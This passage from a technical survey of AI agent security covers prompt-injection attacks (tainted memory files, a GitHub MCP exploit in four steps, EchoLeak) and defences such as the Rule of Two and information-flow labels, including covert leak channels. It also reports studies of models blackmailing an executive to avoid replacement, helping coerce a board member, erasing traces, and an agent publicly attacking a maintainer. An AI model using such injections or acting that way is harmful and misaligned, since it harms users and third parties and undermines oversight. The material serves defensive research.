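The sign $\prec$ means "comes before", and the three terms stand for the tainted write, the later read and the action. The steps may be weeks apart, and a check on any single session would miss the connection. Memory files are especially exposed because the harness reloads them automatically. In tests on three open-source agent frameworks, not named in the paper, text from one message spread through such files and ordinary messages between agents until it had affected three agents in a chain, with no human action after the first message.

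In an exposed read, $R^{\uparrow}$, the file's contents reach either the context of a model that can act or another component with authority, such as a configuration loader. In an opaque read, $R^{\circ}$, trusted software reads the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or a verdict that the file is valid. If Ana's harness runs a checker on a deployment file and gives the model only "invalid port, line 12", the read is opaque. It becomes exposed if the checker quotes the faulty line in full, because the model then receives text chosen by whoever wrote that line.

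The distinction allows a narrower rule than a ban on reading. For each file, Zha and Wang require every exposed read to come before any tainted write. Their runtime enforces this in a slightly looser form:

$$\text{Tainted}(f) \wedge R^{\uparrow}(f) \wedge \text{HighCap} \Rightarrow \text{deny}.$$

Here HighCap means the model still has permission for high-risk actions. The agent may therefore read a tainted file after giving up those permissions, and trusted software may make an opaque read at any time.

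The rule cannot stop an attack that first arrives in a web page or an email, because there is no earlier write to block. In these cases, the runtime lets the agent read the content, then denies high-risk actions or requires approval for them. To protect what the harness reloads, the agent cannot change core configuration while it runs, and its proposed memories go into a separate store. The model cannot approve its own proposals. Software promotes one to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and comes from an allowed source, with limits on its scope, authority and lifetime.

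Zha and Wang prove that these measures together prevent the three-step pattern. The proof assumes that the runtime controls every exposed read and high-risk action and knows which files were clean at the start, that labels persist across sessions, and that only something outside the model can clear a label. It also treats a blocked action as denied, whereas the design lets a person approve it, and the README test suggests that people approve things they should not. Zha and Wang tried the defence on one of the three frameworks, where it stopped every attack they had demonstrated. They report that normal work continued, but they have published no measurements of the overhead.

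This rule could hinder Ana's work considerably. Once her agent has read the outsider's issue, it isn't allowed to push the repair without her approval. The deployment script it edits afterwards also becomes tainted, so the agent can't reread the script while it still has permission to deploy. The rule uses a form of integrity label, and these labels accumulate as an agent works.

Zha and Wang also conclude that reading is more dangerous than writing for agents. Their results support a weaker claim, that reading exposes the model to planted text and the agent's remaining permissions determine what effects the text can have. When they removed one framework's permission to write files, the planted text no longer persisted, though it could still spread through messages. When they removed messaging, the text persisted but did not spread.

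### Training models to resist

Instead of restricting the agent, developers can train the model to recognise and ignore planted instructions. This would suit work like Ana's, since a model that resists injection can read anything and keep its permissions. Such resistance seems to require deliberate training. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, found that greater general ability does not by itself make a model robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a model's family and training method mattered more than its raw ability. In the public competition it describes, 464 people made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. All 13 models failed at least sometimes, and attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model.

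Recent models resist prompt injection much better than their predecessors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report published with the model in July 2026, reports results on 1,130 attacks from a later round of human red-teaming. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. In a separate test on coding tasks, where an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI used an attacking model, trained through self-play in which attacker and defender improve against each other, to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection.

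A low rate per attempt can still leave an attacker with good prospects. If attempts were independent, each with probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For $p = 0.56\%$ and $n = 200$ this gives about 67%, but in Anthropic's coding test the automated attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. Successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, so the average understates the risk in a weak one. Extra software that inspects tool results before the model acts on them reduced the number of broken scenarios to four.

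The results also depend on who runs the test and in what setting. On Anthropic's set of attacks, attackers succeeded against the main GPT-5.6 model within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, barely less than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5. This small difference does not fit well with OpenAI's account, although Anthropic is a competitor and a fixed set of attacks measures something different from OpenAI's training. VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but that in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attacker's cumulative success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

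A more fundamental objection is that a fixed set of attacks cannot represent an opponent who adjusts to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes its own training method, reports an adaptive attack that made no headway against most of the models tested. It does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the attack's optimisation may have failed.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attacker built at Google DeepMind. Sixteen agents work in eight teams, see how the target model responds, share notes and refine the most promising texts. They get at most 320 attempts per scenario. The researchers prepared 100 scenarios and counted an attack as successful only if the target made one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which every attempt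 failed.

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon scored 100% until an equally capable model attacked it. The perfect score reflected the earlier attacker's weakness as well as Argon's strength, though the gap between Argon and the other models shows that training had still achieved a great deal. Argon was effective as an attacker partly because it was good at making the planted tool call look like a step the user's task required. The same ambiguity makes a README hard to judge.

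The experiment was in some respects harsher than normal use, because the attackers' goals were harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse, and Google's defences outside the model were switched off. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own adaptive tests, noting that real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and risk detection with each attempt. These limits on attackers matter somewhat less with planted files, because an attacker can test attacks privately on a commercial model and a public harness, then publish the text that worked. Every agent that reads it gives the attacker another chance.

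Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely on training alone, and Anthropic's browser tests support this. Against Opus 5 by itself, 3.7% of attack attempts succeeded. When Anthropic added inspection of incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its optimistic title from the second result, which depends on the added safeguards as well as the model. That result also concerns web pages, which the agent has no standing duty to obey. With an instruction file like the one in Downloads, the harness presents the attacker's text as guidance to follow, so the model can resist only by questioning a file it would normally be right to trust.

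## Confidential facts found in files

An agent running as Ana is allowed to read customers.csv and post public comments. If it quotes two rows of the file in a comment, strangers learn customers' names even though no access check fails. The operating system checks only the read, the project's website checks only that the comment came from Ana's account, and neither has information about the other step.

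Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, calls this kind of combined effect semantic privilege escalation. It occurs when an agent makes a sequence of tool calls $a_1, \dots, a_n$, each of which its permissions allow, and the sequence as a whole goes beyond what the permissions were for. With $E$ for the effect of a call or a sequence and $I$ for the intended scope,

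$$E(a_i) \in I \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \text{but} \qquad E(a_1 \circ a_2 \circ \cdots \circ a_n) \notin I.$$

In Ana's case, $a_1$ reads the file and $a_2$ posts the comment. Chu points out that access control cannot detect the problem if it evaluates each call separately. The survey lists semantic privilege escalation among attacks. But the definition requires neither an attacker nor a software fault, so it also covers honest mistakes.

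The definition depends on an intended scope that usually nobody has written down. Whether posting the comment was authorised, even taken alone, is also debatable, because a rule permitting comments would allow it but a check on where the text came from would refuse it. Filtering based only on the comment is harder, because a table of real names looks much like a table of invented ones.

### Mistakes and inferences

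Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a leak that involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in his inbox. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't supposed to learn them yet. An agent trying to be helpful might include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco. The same reply would have been fine if Priya had copied Marco on her email, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the reply is a leak. Microsoft's remedy is to record who may read each piece of text and carry that record through to whatever the agent writes.

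An agent can also reveal something that no single file contains. Suppose Ana asks for a public note about the failed deployment and tells the agent not to name customers. An error log shows that the failure erased the records of one customer, whose data is in the Norwegian data centre along with that of 11 others. A support schedule shows that this customer pays for telephone support, as 30 customers do. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the sets of customers that fit each document, it could easily happen that

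$$|C_1| = 12, \qquad |C_2| = 30, \qquad |C_1 \cap C_2| = 1.$$

A note about "a Norwegian customer with telephone support" then identifies the customer to anyone who knows the client list.

Checking whether each source is confidential doesn't prevent this, and Microsoft's remedy doesn't fully prevent it. If every employee may open both files, every employee may also receive the conclusion, even though it could be more sensitive than anything in either file. People can also piece facts together this way, but an agent can search hundreds of files in a few minutes and may include a revealing detail simply because it makes the note more informative.

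### From a public issue to a private repository

An attacker can bring about the same combination of reading and sending on purpose. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published in May 2025 by a company that sells security software for agents, demonstrates this on GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. The agent was Claude Desktop running Claude Opus 4. It reached the user's repositories through GitHub's official MCP server, the connector between an agent and a GitHub account. The attack had four steps:

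1. The attacker opened an issue in the user's public repository, as any member of the public can. The programmer Simon Willison quotes part of it in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The attacker wrote that the project's author deserved more recognition, and asked the reader to go through the README files in all of the author's repositories and add a chapter.
2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
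3. The agent read the planted issue, followed it, and read the private repositories.
4. The agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. It contained facts from the private ones.

Anyone could then read the names of the user's private projects, a plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. In Microsoft's version of the attack, the data leaks through a public comment instead of a pull request.

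The researchers had created the repositories for the demonstration, so there was no real victim, and one success doesn't show how often the attack would work. A newer model would probably follow the instructions in such an issue less often. But a model that did follow them would still have all the permissions it needed, and Invariant Labs stress that GitHub's server contained no bug to patch. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, though many users choose "Always Allow". Even a careful user might approve every step, because reading a README and opening a pull request both look like ordinary work.

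Invariant Labs propose a rule that an agent may use only one repository per session. This would have stopped the attack, because the agent could not have opened the private repositories after reading the public issues. The company says the rule keeps full functionality within authorised boundaries, which seems optimistic, since much programming involves two repositories at once. The rule also covers only GitHub actions, so Ana's agent could read customers.csv from her disk and post it in a public issue without breaking the rule, because it would have used only one repository.

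The security firm Aim Security had already discovered a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office documents, in January 2025. It made the weakness public that June, after Microsoft had fixed it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like normal business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The email's instructions lead Copilot to put private data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

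Copilot could not send email by itself, so a list of its tools would not have included this way of sending data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In that attack, OpenAI's servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

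### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists the three conditions these attacks need: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can receive an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it out. Willison names more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft since 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by closing the outward channel. But when a user creates the combination by connecting several tools to one agent, no vendor can fix it. A single tool can also supply all three conditions, as GitHub's server did.

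Willison advises such users to avoid the combination altogether, because he doesn't trust filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he discusses a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

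The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An agent that deletes a database on a stranger's instructions needs no outward channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the conditions:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read messages only from trusted senders (which removes A), work in a test environment without real mail (which removes B), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft (which removes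 C).

Removing an element blocks some harms and leaves others, as the table shows for Ana's agent.

| What the agent lacks | What this blocks | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A: untrusted content | A stranger's text cannot direct the agent. | The agent takes customers.csv for test data and posts it. |
| B: private data and sensitive systems | The agent has no secrets to leak. | A stranger's text leads the agent to post spam under Ana's name. |
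| C: external communication and changes of state | The agent cannot send data out or delete anything. | A stranger's text leads the agent to give Ana false advice, and she acts on it. |

Neither rule protects much against an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion needed only B and C, since nobody had planted anything. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve. Even the restriction to trusted recipients would not have protected Priya's figures, because Marco is a colleague whom Alex presumably trusts.

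Whether A and C are safe together is disputed. Meta's diagram marks the combination as safe, and Willison at first praised the rule without objecting. He later added a correction to his post, also quoted on Hacker News (simonw, 2025), saying that untrusted input plus the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data. Meta could reply that an agent able to damage anything important has access to a sensitive system, and so also has property B. That defence works for a production database, but less well for Ana's public account, which holds no secrets but could still be used to embarrass her. The answer depends on how broadly one reads "sensitive", which Meta doesn't settle.

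Repairing the deployment would break the Rule of Two, because Ana's agent reads an outsider's issue (A), opens .env (B) and pushes code to production (C). Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems. Ana's agent can't do the same because its last step is to push the repair. It would have to ask Ana for approval or start again with a fresh context, and any notes it carried over might contain the outsider's text.

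The properties are also hard to assign in advance when an agent chooses its own files. An agent that starts with A and C acquires B when it opens a file containing a working token. Whoever configured the agent may not have known the token was there, just as Crane didn't know what his own token could do.

### Facts as leverage over people

An agent can use a private fact to pressure someone. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for this in its 2025 agentic misalignment study. According to AlgeriaTech News, the researchers placed each model in a simulated company, where it could read internal email and send messages without anyone's approval. In one scenario, the model learned from the email that an executive was having an affair and that the company was about to replace the model. The researchers then observed whether it used the affair to stop the replacement.

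Fortune (2025) gives blackmail rates for five of the models: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates are not typical of all 16 models. The finding for the whole group, which Willison quotes, is only that models from every developer resorted to blackmail or similar conduct "in at least some cases". According to AlgeriaTech News, adding explicit prohibitions to the prompt, a kind of safeguard many agents rely on today, reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4 from 96% to 37%.

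In this experiment, a check on who may learn the fact would have allowed the threatening message, because the executive already knew about the affair. Blackmail also doesn't require an attacker or untrusted content, only ordinary email and the ability to reply. An agent with only properties B and C can therefore blackmail someone while complying with the Rule of Two.

The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers made harmful conduct the only way for the model to avoid replacement or reach its goal, and they put the compromising fact where the model would find it. A rate of 96% in such a scenario is very weak evidence of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone, but it does show that the safety training of the time failed to rule the behaviour out.

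Anthropic later investigated why. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4's safety training consisted largely of chat conversations without tools, and so didn't prepare the model to act as an agent. They hypothesize that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI often go. In support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

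They also compared ways of training the behaviour out. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three scenarios, one of them blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked equally well. These conversations are very unlike the test, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to other situations.

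A low score on the blackmail test can therefore be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero after training on scenarios resembling the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic has since reported much better results for later Claude models on the original test, but it is assessing its own products, and the results don't cover other developers' models.

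In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for new failures in more recent models from several developers. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped its user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. In another, it searched files synced from the user's former wife to prepare for a divorce settlement, then removed the traces. In both, the model was serving its user and had no goal of its own to protect, which may be the more likely way for a model to use confidential facts as leverage in practice. Lynch and colleagues don't give rates for these two cases, so the cases show what a 2026 model can do but not how often it does it.

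An autonomous agent has also pressured someone in a real incident, though apparently without using private files. Lynch and colleagues recount that a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected a change the agent had proposed. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### Permission to read and permission to tell

An access list records which people may open a file. Someone who relies on it to decide whether to pass on a fact from the file may wrongly withhold the fact or wrongly share it. For example, a customer who asks Ana what her company has stored about him is probably entitled to his own row of customers.csv, even though he isn't allowed to open the file. Ben is allowed to open it, but that doesn't entitle him to a list of customers' home addresses for a private mailing.

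Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains why. It holds that a disclosure is proper or improper relative to the setting in which people shared the information. Each setting has norms, and a flow of information respects or violates them depending on five things:

$$(\text{sender},\ \text{recipient},\ \text{subject},\ \text{type of information},\ \text{terms of transmission}).$$

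A customer gives Ana's company an address so that it can send bills. Her agent could pass the address to the firm that prints the bills, or post it in a public comment. The sender, the subject and the information are the same in both cases, but only in the first do the recipient and the terms fit the purpose for which the customer supplied the address. File permissions usually don't record that purpose.

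*Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) applies similar reasoning to agents. Whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, whether the account is for work or private use, and whether the user wants to clear out junk or destroy sensitive messages. Fixed, handwritten rules can't anticipate all of this for an agent that does many kinds of work. The paper proposes Conseca, a framework that generates a policy for each task as it arises, in a form that a person can check. This helps most when the purpose is clear from the request. With a request as brief as Ana's, a policy written at the start could easily omit a disclosure that the repair turns out to require, or allow one that Ana would have refused.

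People may also disagree about which norms apply. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder named Marcus is closing his company and has GPT-5.5 notify investors that they will share $180,000. The company's files list two bank balances totaling $217,342 and a $35,000 payment to Marcus. In one run, the model found a draft with this payment subtracted and a warning not to mention the $217,000 figure to investors. It passed facts from Marcus's files to the lawyer handling the closure. After Marcus told it to stop, it wrote to investors that they should not rely on the notice.

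The norms of winding up a company arguably favour disclosure, because the lawyer needed accurate figures to do her job and the investors had a strong interest in them. The norms between a user and an agent working on his laptop weigh against it. Lynch and colleagues think the model should not disclose but should refuse to help any further, because it may be wrong about its user's guilt and cannot take a disclosure back. If Marcus was cheating the investors, they would then have to find out for themselves.

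## Tracking what the agent has read with information-flow labels

A file's access list does not follow text that an agent copies out of the file. Information-flow control attaches a label to the data itself and passes that label on to anything a program derives from the data. Microsoft describes the method in three steps: label the data, propagate the labels, and check them before each tool call.

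### How labels combine

Computer scientists worked out the basic rules in the 1970s. In David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's model of military secrecy, a program may not read data above its level or write to a level below it. Kenneth Biba reversed the rules for integrity, so that a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. An agent that opened the outsider's issue would break Biba's strict rule. Biba also described a looser version, in which the program may read the data but its integrity level drops to match. Labels for agents work roughly this way. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) provided a general structure for both secrecy and integrity.

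The structure consists of a set of labels, an order and a join. The order, written $\sqsubseteq$, means "may flow to". Public data may flow to a place for secrets, so public $\sqsubseteq$ secret. Trusted data may go where untrusted data is acceptable, so trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted. The join of two labels, $A \sqcup B$, is the least restrictive label that both may flow to:

$$A \sqsubseteq A \sqcup B, \qquad B \sqsubseteq A \sqcup B, \qquad \text{and if } A \sqsubseteq C \text{ and } B \sqsubseteq C, \text{ then } A \sqcup B \sqsubseteq C.$$

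In a lattice, every two labels have a join and also a greatest label below both, though tracking needs only the joins.

A label can also be a set of people. A confidentiality label of this kind lists everyone who may read the data. If a text draws on two documents, only people allowed to read both may see it, so reader sets combine by intersection. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written the data. Any writer of either document may have influenced the result, so writer sets combine by union. With $R$ for readers and $W$ for possible writers,

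$$(R_1, W_1) \sqcup (R_2, W_2) = (R_1 \cap R_2,\; W_1 \cup W_2).$$

This settles Microsoft's example of the unanswered emails. Alex and Priya may read the email containing the sales figures, and Alex and Marco may read the one in which Marco asks about them. The permitted readers of a reply based on both are

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}.$$

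Marco is not in the set, so the agent cannot send him the reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply automatically.

### Labels for Ana's files

Suppose Ana's request contains no secrets, the README is public, and the agent opens the files in the order shown below. Each row gives the new item's label, then the label of the whole context after the agent has read that item.

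| Item read | Its readers | Its possible writers | Readers of the context | Possible writers of the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | everyone | Ana | everyone | Ana |
| README | everyone | maintainers | everyone | Ana, maintainers |
| customers.csv | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, maintainers |
| .env | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana, Ben, maintainers |
| Outsider's issue | everyone | the outsider | Ana | Ana, Ben, maintainers, the outsider |

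If the company trusts Ana, Ben and the maintainers, the context is trusted until the agent opens the issue. The issue is public, but opening it doesn't widen the set of permitted readers, because the context still contains the token from .env.

The final label would be the same in any order, since intersections and unions don't depend on order, but the order does affect what the agent can do along the way. If it opens the issue right after the README, its context is public but untrusted, and anything it does from then on could be influenced by the outsider's text.

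### The tracking loop in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, build this kind of tracking into the agent loop. Their system, FIDES, can also keep restricted text out of the planner's context by storing it in variables. The basic loop, which does not use variables, works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result. The harness gives it a label that joins the labels of the call, the call's arguments and any stored data the tool may have read.
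2. The harness adds the result to the context and joins the two labels.
3. The model reads the context and proposes a tool call. The call and all its arguments take the label of the context.
4. The harness checks these labels against a policy.
5. If the policy allows the call, the harness runs it. Data that the tool writes receives the same label as the tool's result.

For a tool $f$ with arguments $a_1, \dots, a_n$, let $\ell$ stand for the label of a piece of data, $\ell_f$ for the label of the call and $D(f)$ for the stored data that the tool may read. The label of the result $o$ is then

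$$\ell(o) = \ell_f \sqcup \bigsqcup_{i=1}^{n} \ell(a_i) \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in D(f)} \ell(x).$$

In the tests of FIDES, the agent receives a message when the policy refuses a call, so it can try another way to finish the task.

A deployment script that Ana's agent edits after reading the issue becomes untrusted, as it would under Zha and Wang's rule. The label lasts into later sessions only if something stores it with the file, and ordinary file systems don't do that by default.

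The set $D(f)$ is easy to determine for a tool that fetches one named file, but much harder for a shell command, which can read almost any file on Ana's machine. A cautious harness would have to give the output of every such command the combined label of all those files, unless a sandbox limits what the command can read.

### What the policies allow

Costa and colleagues give two policies as examples. The policy on consequential actions allows a call with serious effects, such as a push to production, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy applies to calls that send data. If $S$ is the set of people who may read an argument and $R$ is the set of people who can read the channel it goes to, the policy requires

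$$R \subseteq S.$$

After reading the README, Ana's agent is allowed to post a public comment and push code. Once it has opened customers.csv, it can still write to Ben but can't post in public. After it opens .env, it can't message Ben either. If Ben can read the production code, a push also sends information to him, so the confidentiality policy would now block pushing the repair even if the new code contained nothing from .env. Reading the outsider's issue then makes the context untrusted, so the policy on consequential actions blocks the push regardless of who can read the code.

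The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection. A planted instruction could still make an agent with a public, untrusted context post something foolish, though not customer names. With both policies, a call that sends data out must be trusted and must go only to people who may read the data.

Both policies would probably have allowed the PocketOS deletion. As far as Crane's account shows, the agent had read nothing written by an outsider, so its context would have counted as trusted. Sending Railway a token that Railway had issued disclosed nothing new. Labels that restrict where a token may go don't limit what the token allows its holder to do.

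### Robust declassification

Companies sometimes need to declassify, or release, confidential data, for example when Ana wants to send a customer his own row of customers.csv. Declassification is robust if an attacker who controls only untrusted data cannot cause it or influence what it releases. Costa and colleagues point out that a system gets a form of robust declassification if it enforces the policy on consequential actions but not the confidentiality policy. The agent can then send data to people outside the data's reader set, but only from a trusted context, so Costa and colleagues assume that any such release is intentional.

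Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel follows this idea. It allows any message from a trusted context, but allows one from an untrusted context only when every member of the channel may read the content. Otherwise, it requires the user's approval and lists the people who would gain access. A planted instruction therefore cannot release the data by itself, although the user could still carelessly approve a request it leads to.

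Assuming that a release from a trusted context is intentional seems too generous for a language model. If Ana's agent has read only the README and customers.csv and mistakes the customer records for test data, robust declassification lets it quote them in a public comment, which the confidentiality policy would have blocked. Costa and colleagues note that models can misread a user's intentions even when all the data is trusted. Robust declassification protects against attackers, but a company that also worries about honest mistakes needs the stricter combination or a person's approval.

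### What the choice of calls can reveal

The confidentiality policy checks the data inside a call, but an observer can also learn something from the fact that the agent made the call. Suppose Ana's agent reads customers.csv and restarts the public website only if a certain hospital is among the customers. The restart command contains no customer data, so the policy has nothing to check. But anyone who knows the condition can watch the website and find out whether the hospital is a customer. This is an implicit flow, whereas quoting the hospital's name in a comment would be an explicit one.

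Noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, rules out both. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two possible states of the company's data, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ if all the public data in them is the same. If $\mathrm{run}(d)$ is the state after the agent has worked on $d$, noninterference requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{run}(d_1) =_L \mathrm{run}(d_2).$$

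The public result must therefore be the same whatever the secrets are. The agent in the example violates this because the website restarts in one case but not the other.

Costa and colleagues claim a weaker property for FIDES, called explicit secrecy. Take one run that starts from $d_1$, and let $g$ be the particular sequence of changes that it makes to the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

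Here $g$ stays fixed while the data changes. If the hospital is a customer, $g$ is "restart the website", which has the same public effect when applied to data without the hospital. If the hospital is not a customer, $g$ is "do nothing", which also has the same public effect with or without the hospital in the data. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy because the definition never compares the two sequences.

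They accept the weaker property because they consider noninterference too restrictive for an agent. Enforcing it would essentially forbid any call that may change public data after any call that may have read a secret. If Ana's agent opened .env to find the fault, it could not then restart the public website. Many older tracking systems, including TaintDroid for Android phones, make the same compromise.

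This leak is often small, but not always negligible. If an observer sees $n$ calls and each could have been any of $k$ kinds, the sequence can reveal up to $n \log_2 k$ bits. Twenty calls of eight possible kinds could reveal up to 60 bits, enough for a random nine-character password. An agent working honestly would rarely come near this limit, but an attacker might design instructions to approach it. The policy on consequential actions makes this harder by blocking important calls from an untrusted context. However, calls it treats as harmless, such as fetching a web page, could still form a signal if the attacker can see them. The proof also does not cover the timing of calls or the length of network messages.

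Tracking implicit flows correctly is difficult even in ordinary code. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show this with CaMeL, a system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. Their example is a version of a program that Denning discussed in the 1970s. It starts with two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, both set to true:

1. If the customer's balance is above a threshold, the program sets *tmp* to false.
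2. If *tmp* is still true, the program sets *rich* to false.
3. If *rich* is still true, the program emails the attacker.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment to *rich* in step 2. The interpreter raises a variable's label only when it executes an assignment, so *rich* stays public and the program sends the email. When the balance is low, the program sends nothing, so the attacker learns whether the balance is high even though the interpreter detects no leak.

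A checker that examines the whole program in advance can take account of assignments that a particular run would skip. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's plan in this way, using a program-counter label, which records what the choice of the current step depended on. For a condition $p$, it checks the steps in each branch under the label

$$pc' = pc \sqcup \lambda(p),$$

where $\lambda(p)$ is the label of the data in the condition. If the website's restart depends on customers.csv, the restart command then inherits the file's restrictions. But this requires a plan that exists before the agent acts, and an agent that chooses each file after reading the last one has no such plan.

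Garby and colleagues found another leak in CaMeL, in the ordinary code that retries failed attempts. Each attempt leaks one bit by revealing whether the policy blocked it. The retry code doesn't track labels, so an attacker could make it repeat the attempt with a different question each time and recover the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues also offer a reason to doubt that noninterference must be impractical. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that generate and run code. Because models choose their outputs at random, the property concerns the probabilities of public results. It also tolerates what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, and the software that runs LLMbda agents is itself covered by the theorems. (Garby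 and colleagues also describe FIDES's theorem as noninterference, but Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy.)

LLMbda can make noninterference less restrictive by isolating conversations. An agent can make a temporary copy of its conversation, read a secret there, and discard the copy. The answer it brings back still carries the secret's label, but the rest of the main conversation does not. On simulated banking tasks, an LLMbda agent completed about as many as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks switched off. But these tests concern planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about how well an agent could work under a strict confidentiality policy.

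### Label creep

In the FIDES loop, the context's label can become more restrictive but never less:

$$\ell(c_t) \sqsubseteq \ell(c_{t+1}).$$

Label creep is the build-up of restrictive labels until they block useful actions. Two emails are enough to cause it. Once Alex's agent has read both, it needs Alex's approval even to send Priya a short note thanking her for the figures, because she isn't a permitted reader of Marco's email.

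Compaction doesn't solve this. The summary derives from the older messages, so it inherits their labels even if it leaves out all the confidential details.

In an ordinary program, a tracker can often determine which inputs a result depends on. If a program adds two numbers, a third number elsewhere in memory has no effect on the sum. With a language model, nobody can yet tell which parts of the context affected an output, so the output has to take the labels of everything in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns of "label explosion", where every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

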